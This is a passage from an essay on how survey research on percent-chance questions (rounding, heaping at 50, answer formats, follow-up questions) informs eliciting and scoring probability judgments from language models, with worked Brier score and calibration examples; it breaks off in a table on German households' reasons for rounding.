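# Lessons from survey methodology for eliciting probability judgments from language models

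## Probability questions for people and for language models

A percent-chance question asks for the probability of an event as a number from 0 to 100. Since the early 1990s, economists have used large surveys to ask the public such questions about job loss, income, share prices and death. Researchers now also ask them of large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) traces that work back to 2022 and counts 53 publications. In most of them, researchers simply prompted a model for a number.

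Survey researchers learned early not to take the probabilities people report at face value. People round their answers, and some say 50 when they mean "I don't know". Answers also change with the question wording and answer format. Evaluators of language models often take reported probabilities at face value, and how much of what survey researchers learned applies to models is an open question.

Much of the evidence on people comes from the US Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed Americans over 50 every two years since 1992. The University of Michigan runs the study, mainly with money from the National Institute on Aging (Smith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023, user guide to the *Psychosocial and Lifestyle Questionnaire 2006*). Between 2002 and 2014, each round contained 22 to 38 percent-chance questions, and a single question received roughly 5,000 to 30,000 answers (Giustinelli,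 Manski and Molinari, 2018, *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*).

The Health and Retirement Study's *HRS 2020 -- Section P* (2020) gives the exact script. The interviewer explains that 0 means absolutely no chance and 100 means absolutely sure to happen. As an example, someone who thinks rain is very unlikely tomorrow might say 10 percent. Later, the interviewer asks respondents under 65: "What is the percent chance that you will live to be 75 or more?" If someone answers exactly 50, the interviewer asks whether they think dying before 75 and living to 75 are about equally likely, or are "just unsure about the chances". Anyone who cannot or will not answer the first three percent-chance questions is asked no more of them, so the published answers leave out the people least at ease with the scale.

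An evaluator might ask a language model to name the capital of Australia and then to give the probability that its answer is correct. The model writes "Canberra" and then something like "Confidence: 0.78", a format given as an example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). In a fuller version, the model lists several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities that must sum to 1. The event being judged is the correctness of the model's own answer. If the model gives its answer a low probability, a system can decline to answer, check an outside source, or pass the question to a stronger model or a human expert.

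Other evaluations use questions about events outside the conversation. In a forecasting test, the event is an election result or a price that nobody knows yet, and the evaluator scores the probability once the outcome is known. A risk estimate is the probability of an outcome in a particular case, such as the chance that a patient with a certain record will be back in hospital within a month.

### From intentions to percent chance

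In the decades after the war, American surveys asked households whether they intended to buy a car, and economists used the replies to predict sales, with unimpressive results. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, suspected that people say they intend to buy when they think the probability of buying is high enough. In an experiment at the Census Bureau, the same households were asked about both their intentions and their purchase probabilities, and interviewers later recorded what they had bought. The probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car buying as the intentions did, and the intentions added nothing once the probabilities were in the regression.

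The gain came largely from people who had said they did not intend to buy. This group accounts for most actual purchases, and many of its members reported a probability above zero. A tenth of the sample had answered "don't know" about their intentions, but all of them gave a probability. Juster found that these probabilities separated more likely buyers from less likely ones, though a question that everybody answers can also collect numbers from people who have no probability in mind. Households also bought more cars than their average probability implied.

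In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989), the economist Charles Manski later showed how little yes-or-no answers can reveal even in the best case, when respondents know their true probabilities and say yes whenever the probability is above one half. Between 50 and 100 percent of those who say yes may follow through, as may between 0 and 50 percent of those who say no. If a share *s* of the population says yes, the rate of the behavior therefore lies between *s*/2 and (1 + *s*)/2, an interval 50 percentage points wide whatever the value of *s*. For example, if everyone has a 51 percent chance of working next year, everyone is right to say yes, even though 49 percent turn out not to work.

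Real answers sometimes fall outside even these limits. In a survey of the high-school class of 1972, only 16 percent of the men who expected to be taking vocational or technical courses a year later did so, although the best case requires at least half. Among the women, 32 percent expected to be homemakers a year later and 27 percent were, which is well inside the permitted range of 16 to 66 percent.

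Questions with verbal answers have a different weakness. The General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, asked workers whether losing their job was very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that people may mean different things by "fairly likely", and that four categories leave out most of what a worker may know. Numerical answers share a scale, and researchers can check them against the rules of probability and against actual outcomes. Most respondents were willing to give numerical answers and used the whole scale, though with a good deal of rounding. Sceptics had predicted that the public would refuse such questions or would answer only 0, 50 and 100.

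### Understanding, recall, judgment, report

Survey methodologists divide answering a question into steps. In *Survey Research*, Krosnick (1999) describes a respondent who interprets the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines what comes up into a judgment, and translates that judgment into one of the available answers. For the question about living to 75, a respondent might decide what the question covers, remember a father's heart attack and a recent clean bill of health, judge that the odds are fairly good, and answer "80".

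The wording of a question first affects how people understand it. *Survey Questionnaire Construction* (Martin, 2006) describes an experiment in which one random group was asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy and another whether it should "forbid" them. Support for free speech was more than 20 percentage points higher in the "forbid" group. Wording may also affect recall, since a question about dying before 75 may bring different facts to mind than one about living past 75. Wording can influence judgment through anchoring, which pulls answers toward any number the question mentions. For this reason, when Manski and a colleague measured income expectations, they first asked each person for the lowest and highest income possible, then based the later questions on those figures.

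The answer format affects the last step, when a respondent turns a vague sense of the odds into a number, a mark on a line or a phrase. Rounding, the use of one value for a whole interval of beliefs, may also arise at this step. Giustinelli and colleagues repeat earlier suggestions that people may round to keep communication simple or because they have only partial knowledge. In the first case, the respondent has a more exact number but doesn't report it. In the second, the judgment was never more exact than the answer. In both cases, answers pile up on multiples of 5 and 10, a pattern called heaping.

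An answer of 50 is even harder to interpret. It can be a considered estimate or a rounded 47. It can also be a focal answer, which a respondent picks because 0, 50 and 100 stand out on the scale, or a fifty-fifty answer, which means "I don't know". Krosnick's theory of satisficing (settling for a passable answer to save effort) offers one explanation for the last two. Under strong satisficing, the respondent skips recall and judgment and chooses a safe answer, such as the midpoint. Another respondent may search memory conscientiously, fail to arrive at a number, and say 50 because the interviewer is waiting.

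These steps are more a way to sort errors than an established account of how people think when they answer. Martin noted that little research showed respondents going through them.

The evidence for language models is thinner. The closest test is Hu and Levy's (2023) *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They took sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and measured the probability that a model gave to the next word. Then they put the same opening inside a question about which word was most likely to come next, and measured the probabilities again. The two sets of figures would be identical if a model's answers perfectly reflected its own predictions. They differed for the six models tested, all from the GPT-3.5 generation or smaller, and the differences generally grew as the task moved further from plain word prediction. This resembles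 a gap between judgment and report, but the experiments concerned grammar and word choice, not the chances of events, and the models are now several generations old.

A resemblance between models and people can also mislead, because the same effect can have different causes. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) applies the four steps to a method in which a program compares a model's free-text answer with a written description of each point on a scale, then uses the similarities to place the answer on the scale. The scale's wording affects the result, as it does with people, but here the reason is that rewording a point changes its measured distance from the answer, not that a respondent interprets the label differently.

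### Two ways to read a probability from a model

A verbalized probability is one that the model writes in its answer, such as "70". A token probability is one that the model's output layer assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the prompt is a yes/no question about rain tomorrow, an evaluator can add up the probabilities of the various spellings of "yes", do the same for "no", and rescale the two totals so that they sum to 1, which might give 0.8 for "yes". The model's design does not force this figure to match the number it writes when the prompt asks for a percentage.

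Evaluators often have to ask a model to state its probabilities because they can't read them from the output layer. Wang and Zhang note that many commercial models are available only through interfaces that hide this layer.

What remains is to ask repeatedly and count. Models normally choose each token by a random draw, and a setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. If the output layer gives token *i* the raw score $z_i$, the model draws that token with probability

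$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

If a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8, the share of "yes" over many one-word answers approaches 80 percent at temperature *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5, the odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and the share rises to 94 percent. At *T* = 2, it falls to 67 percent. Near *T* = 0, every answer is "yes". An evaluator who treats the share as the model's probability is therefore partly measuring the temperature setting.

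Repeated sampling of verbalized probabilities instead produces a spread of written numbers. A model might write "70" in 60 runs out of 100 and "80" in the other 40, for an average of 74. At temperature zero it would write "70" nearly every time, but that agreement would not be a sign of confidence. When a model reasons in text before answering, a token probability read at the end depends on that particular chain of reasoning, and another run may produce a different figure.

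### Calibration, coherence and two scores

Reported probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events occur, so about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence should be right. They are coherent when the answers to related questions are consistent with each other. For example, the chance of living to 85 cannot exceed the chance of living to 75, and the chances of rain and no rain must sum to 100 percent. A researcher can check coherence without waiting for outcomes, but coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Some of the coherence may also come from the procedure, as in the income survey, where interviewers told respondents when a later answer contradicted an earlier one.

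Suppose a model answers five questions and attaches a probability to each answer.

| Answer | Reported probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | wrong (0) | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.6 | right (1) | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.6 | wrong (0) | 0.36 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 1.35/5 = 0.27. Lower is better, and reporting 0.5 for every question, which gives no information, would have scored 0.25, so these confident-looking probabilities did slightly worse.

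Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The three answers at 0.9 had an accuracy of 2/3, a gap of 0.233. The two at 0.6 had an accuracy of 1/2, a gap of 0.1. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the model had reported 0.6 for all five, its ECE would have been zero, because three of the five were right, but its confidence would no longer distinguish one answer from another. Five answers are far too few to judge calibration reliably.

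The Brier score has a property that ECE lacks: it rewards honesty. For someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at *r* = *p*. The same formula gives the expected cost of a distortion. Rounding 73 to 70 adds 0.0009, next to nothing, while saying 50 with a belief of 90 adds 0.16. Surveys seldom pay respondents by such a rule, Manski explains, partly because researchers often cannot verify what happened.

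### The belief behind the number

Survey work on these distortions mostly assumes that a person holds a belief before answering, either a probability or a range of probabilities, and that the answer distorts it. Giustinelli and colleagues rely on this assumption. They infer from a respondent's other answers how coarsely that person rounds, then replace each number with an interval that should contain the belief. For someone who answers only in tens, 70 becomes roughly 65 to 75.

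Manski concedes that nobody can observe the belief behind an answer, so he relies on whether people's answers are sensible and consistent with one another. He also takes seriously the possibility that some beliefs lack the full structure of a probability, in which case a range would be a more faithful answer than a single number. Still, outside evidence supports the assumption that people's answers reflect beliefs. Juster's respondents bought cars at rates that rose with the probabilities they had reported, so their answers tracked something that also shaped their later behavior.

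It is unclear what in a model would correspond to a person's belief. Hu and Levy could treat direct readings of next-word probability as the truth because the output layer computes exactly that. No such standard exists for the chance that a stranger lives to 75. The token probability of "yes" is the probability that a certain word comes next, and it depends on how people write about such matters, how the developer trained the model to reply, and whatever the model encodes about mortality. The verbalized number is no more reliable. Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication. People write "70 percent" far more often than "73 percent", so a model trained on their text could produce 70 without having rounded it from a more precise estimate.

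Evaluators can measure calibration and compute Brier scores without deciding whether a language model has beliefs, because both need only reported probabilities and outcomes. If answers given at 90 percent are right two times in three, an evaluator can adjust for that. Undoing a distortion such as rounding requires an assumption about what the model holds internally. Widening a reported 70 percent to an interval from 65 to 75 percent recovers information only if the model holds some more exact quantity within that interval.

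## Rounding and fifty percent answers in household surveys

Answers to percent-chance questions cluster on a few numbers. The 1998 round of the Health and Retirement Study surveyed more than 22,000 people and contained seventeen such questions. *Cognition and Wealth* (Lillard and Willis, 2001) reports that, on average, 52 percent of the answers were 0 or 100 and another 15 percent were 50. Some of these are good estimates, since a person whose parents have died can reasonably put the chance of an inheritance near 0. A single answer doesn't show whether it is a good estimate, so researchers have looked for clues in the pattern of answers the same people gave to dozens of questions over many years.

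### How finely people answer

Giustinelli and colleagues gathered the answers to 53 questions from the seven rounds between 2002 and 2014. Between 16,000 and 20,400 people took part in each round, and participants gave an average of 107 answers each over the whole period. The responses to six of the questions divide as follows, in percent.

| Chance of... | No answer | 0 or 100 | 50 | 25 or 75 | Other multiples of 10 | Other multiples of 5 | Any other number |
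|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living to 75 | 3.8 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 8.2 | 39.0 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Health limiting work within 10 years | 4.4 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 8.7 | 36.1 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Mutual funds rising by next year | 15.7 | 9.3 | 24.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Working full time after 62 | 1.1 | 33.3 | 14.4 | 5.5 | 38.8 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Leaving $10,000 or more | 4.6 | 51.8 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 27.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
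| Receiving an inheritance within 10 years | 3.2 | 75.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 11.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Only about 1 or 2 percent of responses to these questions don't end in 0 or 5. The share of 50 percent answers ranges by topic from 4 percent for receiving an inheritance to 31 percent for health limiting work. People also favor 25 and 75 over other numbers ending in 5. When people were asked about their chance of living to age 75, 8.2 percent of responses were 25 or 75, and 5.2 percent were one of the other eight numbers ending in 5.

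Most people who answer 50 percent can use the rest of the scale, and do so on other questions. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people by the finest answer they gave in a survey round. Only 4 to 6 percent used nothing but 0, 50 and 100. For 26 to 34 percent, the finest answer was another multiple of 10, and for 43 to 51 percent it was a multiple of 5. A further 10 to 14 percent gave at least one answer from 1 to 4 or from 96 to 99, and 2 to 4 percent gave an unrounded number between 6 and 94. A short questionnaire makes people's rounding look coarser than it is. When the researchers counted only the twelve questions that appeared in every round, the share who used nothing but 0, 50 and 100 rose to between 10 and 20 percent.

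Many people round less near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Depending on whether the questions concerned health, personal finances or the economy, 40 to 61 percent of respondents gave more precise answers in the tails (below 25 and above 75) than in the center, and only 3 to 7 percent did the reverse. This makes sense because going from 1 to 5 percent makes an event five times as likely, while going from 51 to 55 percent makes it only about 8 percent more likely. Part of the gap could arise because people who give most of their answers near the ends have more chances to give a precise one there, but responses to a question about mutual funds suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Multiples of 10, excluding 0, 50 and 100, were about equally common in the tails (18.5 percent of responses) and the center (19.3 percent). Yet numbers that are not multiples of 5 were several times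 as common in the tails (0.8 percent) as in the center (0.1 percent), although each region contains forty of them.

Rounding habits persist, but less strongly than the headline figures suggest. From one round to the next, 41 to 44 percent of people stayed in the same one of seven categories, and about 80 percent stayed in the same category or moved to a neighboring one. Giustinelli and colleagues call this stability remarkable, but chance alone would produce much of it, because most people belong to one of two neighboring categories, those whose finest answer is a multiple of 10 and those whose finest answer is a multiple of 5. If people's categories in 2008 and 2010 were unrelated, the overall shares imply that about 31 percent would still be in the same category and about 72 percent in the same or a neighboring one, compared with the actual 41.5 and 80 percent. However, a single unusual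 answer is enough to move a person into a new category, which makes habits look less stable than they are.

People with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests round less, on every subject and in both the tails and the center. The effect of cognition is clearest among the people who round most coarsely. Among white women in their fifties with a bachelor's degree, the researchers' regression predicts that 3.1 percent of those scoring one standard deviation below average on cognition round as coarsely as possible on health questions, compared with 1.5 percent of those scoring one standard deviation above. People over 80 round more than people in their fifties, even at the same cognitive score.

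### Can rounding produce the fifties?

Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, tried to separate rounded fifties from fifty-fifty answers by comparing the heap at 50 with the heaps at 0 and 100. They used seven rounds of the Health and Retirement Study, from 1994 to 2006, and four questions about leaving a bequest of at least $10,000, receiving an inheritance, working full time past 62, and health limiting work.

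In their model, a person first either declines to answer, gives a fifty-fifty answer unrelated to any probability, or gives a real probability. Someone who gives a real probability then rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. The chance of observing a 50 is therefore

$$P(50) = f + a\sum_{k} r_k\, P\left(50-\tfrac{k}{2} < b < 50+\tfrac{k}{2}\right),$$

where *f* is the chance of a fifty-fifty answer, *a* is the chance that the person gives a real probability, $r_k$ is the chance of rounding to the nearest *k*, and *b* is the underlying belief. Rounding to the nearest 10 turns beliefs between 45 and 55 into a 50, and rounding to the nearest 50 does the same to everything between 25 and 75.

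The numbers of 0 and 100 answers help to estimate *f*. People who round to the nearest 50 turn beliefs below 25 into 0 and beliefs above 75 into 100. If a hundred such people had beliefs spread evenly over the scale, about 50 would answer 50, about 25 would answer 0 and about 25 would answer 100. Coarse rounding that produces many fifties should therefore produce extra zeros and hundreds as well. When there are more fifties than rounding would produce given the number of zeros and hundreds, the model counts the excess as fifty-fifty answers.

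The question about health limiting work has such a surplus. In the latest round available, 32 percent of respondents answered 50, while few answered 0 or 100. By the model's estimates, no one rounded to the nearest 50 on this question, and fifty-fifty answers made up 22 percent of all responses, or roughly 70 percent of the fifties. On the question about leaving $10,000, 6.7 percent answered 50, and the estimated share of fifty-fifty answers was only 0.05 percent. On the question about receiving an inheritance, the figures were 3.9 and 0.5 percent.

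Kleinjans and van Soest conclude that rounding explains almost all the fifties on three of the four questions, but this is too strong for the question about working past 62. There, 14.7 percent of respondents answered 50, and the model estimated that 4.5 percent of responses were fifty-fifty answers, or nearly a third of the fifties.

Kleinjans and van Soest also assume that people's beliefs follow a bell curve whose center depends on things like age, wealth and health, and they count any part of the curve below 0 as 0 and any part above 100 as 100. If more people are truly certain they will inherit nothing than this curve allows, the model would attribute the extra zeros to coarse rounding, and then some of the fifties too. This is a real risk for the two inheritance questions, where half to three quarters of responses are 0 or 100 and many people have good reasons for those answers.

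The model fits with other signs of uncertainty. People who were more likely to answer fifty-fifty on a question were also more likely to leave it unanswered, with correlations between the two tendencies from 0.48 to 0.97 depending on the question. On the question about health limiting work, college graduates were about 8 percentage points less likely to answer fifty-fifty than otherwise similar people who had stopped at high school.

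### Fifties that contradict the person's own range

Researchers can also identify fifty percent answers that don't express a real probability judgment by comparing them with the same person's other answers. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, did this with the Survey of Economic Expectations, an American telephone survey. Between July 1999 and March 2001, its interviewers asked people to imagine investing $1,000 in a diversified stock fund and to name the lowest and highest amounts the investment could be worth a year later. They then asked for the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts, chosen from that range by a fixed rule.

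Someone who gave a range of $1,050 to $1,400 would first be asked the chance of ending above $1,000. They have already said the fund could not fall that low, so their answer should be close to 100. Gouret allows for imprecise ranges by letting the chance of ending at or below the stated minimum be as high as 10 percent, so any answer from 90 to 100 is consistent. An answer of 50 is at least 40 points too low, and Gouret classes answers that far off as uninformative. He makes no assumption about the shape of respondents' probability distributions.

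Of the 236 people who answered 50 to the first question, 150 (64 percent) failed the test. Among those whose answers were complete enough for Gouret's later analysis, the share was 66 percent. These are minimums, because the test works only when the first amount lies outside the person's range. When it lies inside, any answer could be consistent, so Gouret classifies the answer's type as unknown. An answer of 50 cannot pass the test, so the other 36 percent are not known to be informative.

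When the amount fell inside the person's range, so that 50 could make sense, 24 percent of people answered 50, and 17 percent still did when it fell outside the range and 50 made no sense. If most of the 50s were carefully thought-out estimates, very few people should have answered 50 in the second case.

Gouret's assumption is weak, but people may use the words "lowest possible" even more loosely than he allows. In an earlier survey about income, some respondents had to give the chance that their income would fall below the minimum they had just named, and their median answer was 20 percent. Gouret can raise his allowance from 10 to 20 percent and lower the cutoff from 40 to 30 points without changing which answers fail, but half of those respondents gave 20 percent or more. The test would also class a sincere 50 percent chance of a gain as uninformative if the person named $1,000 as the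 lowest value, as someone might who thinks the fund will at worst stand still. And when the two answers conflict, the person may have considered the 50 carefully and given the range carelessly.

Fifties made up 62 percent of the answers that failed, and most of the rest were other multiples of 10 or 5. This is a problem for Kleinjans and van Soest, who assume that only a 50 can be uninformative, and for anyone who discards doubtful fifties but trusts an answer of 80.

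### Why the two results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Three of the four that Kleinjans and van Soest studied concern a person's own work or family money, and answers of 50 are fairly rare on them. Gouret studied the stock market, which many people know little about. On the mutual-fund question in the Health and Retirement Study, a quarter of responses are 50 and only 9 percent are 0 or 100. The pattern is much the same for the question about health limiting work, and it is hard to explain by coarse rounding. The Kleinjans and van Soest model would therefore probably find many 50s on the mutual-fund question that express no probability judgment. It estimates that roughly 70 percent of the 50s on health limiting work are of this kind, which is close to Gouret's figure for stocks.

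Topic can't be the whole explanation, though. In *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (2016), Gouret ran the same check on questions about next year's income and future Social Security benefits. At least 65 percent of the fifties failed on income and at least 84 percent on benefits. People know a lot about their own income, and only 10 percent of respondents answered 50 on that question, about half the share on stocks. But those fifties failed just as often as the ones on stocks. A familiar topic seems to reduce the number of fifties without making the remaining ones more trustworthy.

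The studies also classify bad answers differently. Kleinjans and van Soest treat a 50 from someone whose belief lies anywhere between 25 and 75 as a rounded answer, which contains some information, but not much. In 2015, Gouret called 150 answers of 50 about the stock market uninformative. In 2016, he called the same answers grossly rounded, when he reinterpreted the size of the contradiction as a measure of how imprecise the person's belief was.

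### A belief spread over many values

Kleinjans and van Soest give each person a single underlying probability. Lillard and Willis assume instead that people consider a whole range of probabilities possible and find some more plausible than others. If $f(p)$ describes how plausible each value *p* seems, the probability that should guide the person's decisions is the average,

$$\bar p = \int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp.$$

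According to this account, people with vague beliefs look for the most plausible value, the mode of *f*, and report whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is nearest to it, instead of reporting the average. Hill, Perry and Willis call this the modal response hypothesis in *Estimating Knightian Uncertainty from Survival Probability Questions on the HRS*.

Suppose that $f(p) = 2(1-p)$, so that 0 seems most plausible and higher values seem steadily less plausible. The person would answer 0 even though the average is 33 percent. Now suppose that $f(p) = 6p(1-p)$, which is spread widely around a peak at 50 percent. The person would answer 50, which matches the average, even though the person knows very little. If the hypothesis is right, answers of 0 and 100 may be more misleading than answers of 50, and in 1998 they were more than three times as common.

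Lillard and Willis expected people with vague beliefs to invest more cautiously. To test this, they used the share of probability questions that a person answered with a number other than 0, 50 or 100 as an index of how precise that person's beliefs were. People with a higher index kept more of their savings in risky assets, and those assets grew faster. This fits the theory, but skill with numbers could also lead people to give finer answers and invest more in shares.

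Hudomiet and Willis (2013), in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, later applied the hypothesis to questions about survival. Their model could reproduce the unusually large shares of 0, 50 and 100 answers, and it estimated low-probability events more accurately than the models researchers typically use. They also found that a recent health shock made people less certain of their survival. A habit of speaking in round numbers would not obviously change after an illness, so this finding favors the view that some of these answers reflect real uncertainty.

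### Why a person rounded

None of these methods can show why someone rounded. Giustinelli and colleagues point out that rounding for simplicity produces the same pattern in the data as rounding because one knows too little.

Differences between groups also don't show whether people round because they are uncertain. Educated people may round less because they know more about their pensions and health, or because they are more comfortable with percentages. Kleinjans and van Soest found that Black respondents rounded less than otherwise similar white respondents on some questions, but were more likely to leave questions unanswered. If rounding and nonresponse both came purely from uncertainty, the group that rounded less should also have left fewer questions unanswered.

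A follow-up question in the Health and Retirement Study shows more clearly what people mean when they answer 50. Gouret reports that in 2008, 2,124 of the 3,399 people who answered 50 to the stock-market question (62 percent) said they were unsure of the chances. That is close to the share that failed his own test in a different survey almost a decade earlier. But the follow-up doesn't distinguish people who are unsure because they have never thought about the stock market from those who have thought about it a great deal and concluded that nobody can predict it. Experiments that vary how the question is asked can reveal more about what people mean by 50.

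## Experiments on how people are asked to answer

### A blank box or a visible scale

By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and a surprising number answered 50. In two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) found this excess of 50s when people had to come up with a number themselves, but not when they chose from a scale with the options written out. Fischhoff and De Bruin concluded that some people with no idea of the answer think "fifty-fifty", and that an open question lets them give that as 50.

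Coarse rounding doesn't easily explain the excess, since it would turn small probabilities into zeros. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) also describe interviews in which people who thought aloud while answering often used "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty.

In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) studied what increases the excess of 50s in a large sample of adolescents and adults. People said 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked about the risk to one individual. Children, less educated adults and people who were worse with numbers said it more often. People also said it more often about events they felt they had little control over. Difficulty with arithmetic could explain the other results, but a lack of control doesn't make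 a percentage harder to work out.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman compared answer formats among 5,366 members of a Dutch internet panel. They asked eighteen questions about the chances of events, mostly related to health, such as dying within ten years or getting the flu. A random third of the members typed a number, another third clicked on a line from 0 to 100 percent, and the rest clicked on the same line and then refined their answer in a magnified box around the click.

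Answers of 0, 50 and 100 made up 31 percent of the typed answers but only 5 percent of the answers on either line. Part of that drop occurred because the software stored clicks to two decimals, so a click meant for 50 could be recorded as 49.62. When Bruine de Bruin and Carman rounded all answers to whole numbers, the share was 32 percent for typed answers, 15 percent for the plain line and 20 percent for the magnified one. The share of 50s alone was only 4 or 5 percentage points lower on the lines than in typed answers. Even these figures may overstate how much the lines reduced such answers, because someone aiming for 50 can easily miss by a point or two.

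The lines helped people with weak number skills most. When people typed their answers, those with weak skills gave 0, 50 or 100 about 9 percentage points more often than those with strong skills. The gap almost disappeared when they used the lines.

Fewer fifties are an improvement only if better answers replace them. A person with no idea who would have typed 50 might click anywhere on a line, which would remove the heap at 50 without making the answers any better informed. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) compared answers from the two formats in *What Number Is “Fifty-Fifty”?* and suggested that this is roughly what happens, which led them to a method for redistributing the excess fifties. If they are right, a line can make the data harder to interpret, because it scatters uninformed answers that an analyst could otherwise see as a heap at 50.

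To check whether the lines added noise, Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested whether the answers correlated with facts about the respondents. For example, they looked at whether people who reported a higher chance of dying were older or sicker, and whether people's answers about flu predicted who got a flu shot over the next four months. Most of these correlations were about equally strong in all three formats, and the few that clearly differed were stronger with the lines. This makes a large increase in noise unlikely, but it is weak evidence that the lines made answers more precise, because moving an answer from 50 to 47 barely changes a correlation.

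People's own explanations of their answers are consistent with the thinking-aloud interviews. In a 2012 study that Bruine de Bruin and Carman summarize, people who had answered 50 were more likely than others to say that they had "no idea" or that "no one can know the chances", and less likely to call their number a good estimate. People who chose these explanations also gave probabilities that matched their reported health less well.

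### Asking people whether they rounded

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities*, asked people directly whether they had rounded their answers. In the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study, 1,255 people without dementia gave the percent chance that they would develop it one day. The interviewer then asked whether the number was exact or they were "rounding or approximating". Anyone who had rounded was asked to answer again without rounding, and could give a range if uncertain.

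In the end, 46.5 percent of the sample gave a range, including 6.5 percent who had offered one straight away and people who had first said "don't know" because they felt uncertain. Most of the others had a single number in mind, and about 30 percent of those had rounded it at first. The results varied widely by first answer (all figures in percent; the remainder could not be classified).

| First answer | Called it exact | Had rounded, then gave a single number | Gave a range |
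|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| 50 | 27.9 | 23.6 | 47.6 |
| Whole sample | 34.8 | 14.3 | 46.5 |

Nearly three quarters of the people who answered 0 said their answer was exact. This seems to be evidence against Lillard and Willis's modal response hypothesis, which attributes many answers of 0 to vague beliefs.

I would not put too much weight on their word, however.

 

Medical studies of comparable groups put the lifetime risk of dementia between 14 and 37 percent, so a belief of exactly 0 is hard to justify. Someone who has never thought about the risk, or would rather not, may still confirm an answer of 0 when an interviewer asks about it.

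People who answered 50 gave a range about as often as everyone else, and their ranges were no wider. Giustinelli and colleagues see this as evidence against the fifty-fifty explanation, which predicts that people who answer 50 have especially vague beliefs. But their follow-up was poorly suited to detecting fifty-fifty answers, because the interviewer offered only two choices, exact or rounded, and neither describes a 50 that means "who knows?" The Health and Retirement Study's regular follow-up does offer "unsure" as a choice, and most people who had answered 50 about the stock market chose it.

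People answer 50 percent for several reasons. In the dementia survey, nearly a quarter of these answers came from people who had rounded a single number, and almost half came from people who preferred a range. The format experiments show that some others come from the phrase "fifty-fifty", and that how many do depends on the topic, the respondent and whether a scale is shown.

The interviewer's examples probably influenced some of the ranges people gave. The examples were "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent", which are 20, 10 and 20 points wide. Among people who gave a number and then a range, 61 percent chose a width of exactly 10 or 20 points. Most of the 20-point ranges started at 0, which makes them identical to the first example. Many of these people may have meant it, since 0 to 20 percent is a sensible view of dementia risk, but others were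 probably repeating the example. The finding that nearly half of people prefer a range is therefore more reliable than the median width of 20 points.

### First answers and second answers

Second answers often differed from first ones. About half of the people who rounded their first answer and then gave a single number stayed in the same broad category of answer. Most of the others moved to a finer number, but 12 percent of the whole group moved to a coarser one.

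First answers were also closer to the middle of the scale. People whose second answer was 0 had first answered between 10 and 20 percent on average, while people whose second answer was above 60 had first given lower answers. Giustinelli and colleagues treat the second answer as the true belief, so they conclude that the standard question makes people overstate small probabilities and understate large ones. But random error in both answers would produce the same pattern even if the standard question had no bias. Many people with an extreme second answer would have given it partly because of error, and their first answers would tend to be less extreme.

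A simpler comparison avoids this problem. Of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range, 31 percent gave a range that did not contain their number, and most of these ranges missed it by more than 5 points. This is hard to reconcile with any method that treats a reported 70 as an interval around 70, including the one the same researchers developed from people's rounding habits.

Such differences can change a prediction about behavior. Suppose that long-term care insurance brings a person a benefit *B* if dementia develops and a net loss *C* if it doesn't. Buying makes sense when the probability of dementia, *p*, satisfies

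$$pB \ge (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If the benefit is three times the loss, the threshold is 25 percent. When a person first says 30 percent and then "less than 20 percent", the rule predicts a purchase from the first answer but not from the second. If someone gives a range of 20 to 40 percent, the rule makes no prediction without an assumption about how people decide when their beliefs are vague.

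### The reasons people give for rounding

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has asked households why they round. In July 2024, its survey asked people to divide 100 percent among several ranges of possible inflation over the next year. Of 2,972 households, 92 percent used only multiples of 5. The survey then pointed out to those with round numbers that they seemed to have rounded, and asked for the main reason. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, report the answers of 2,174 households:

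| Main reason | Percent |
|---|---|
| The rounded values are my actual expectations | 41.1 |
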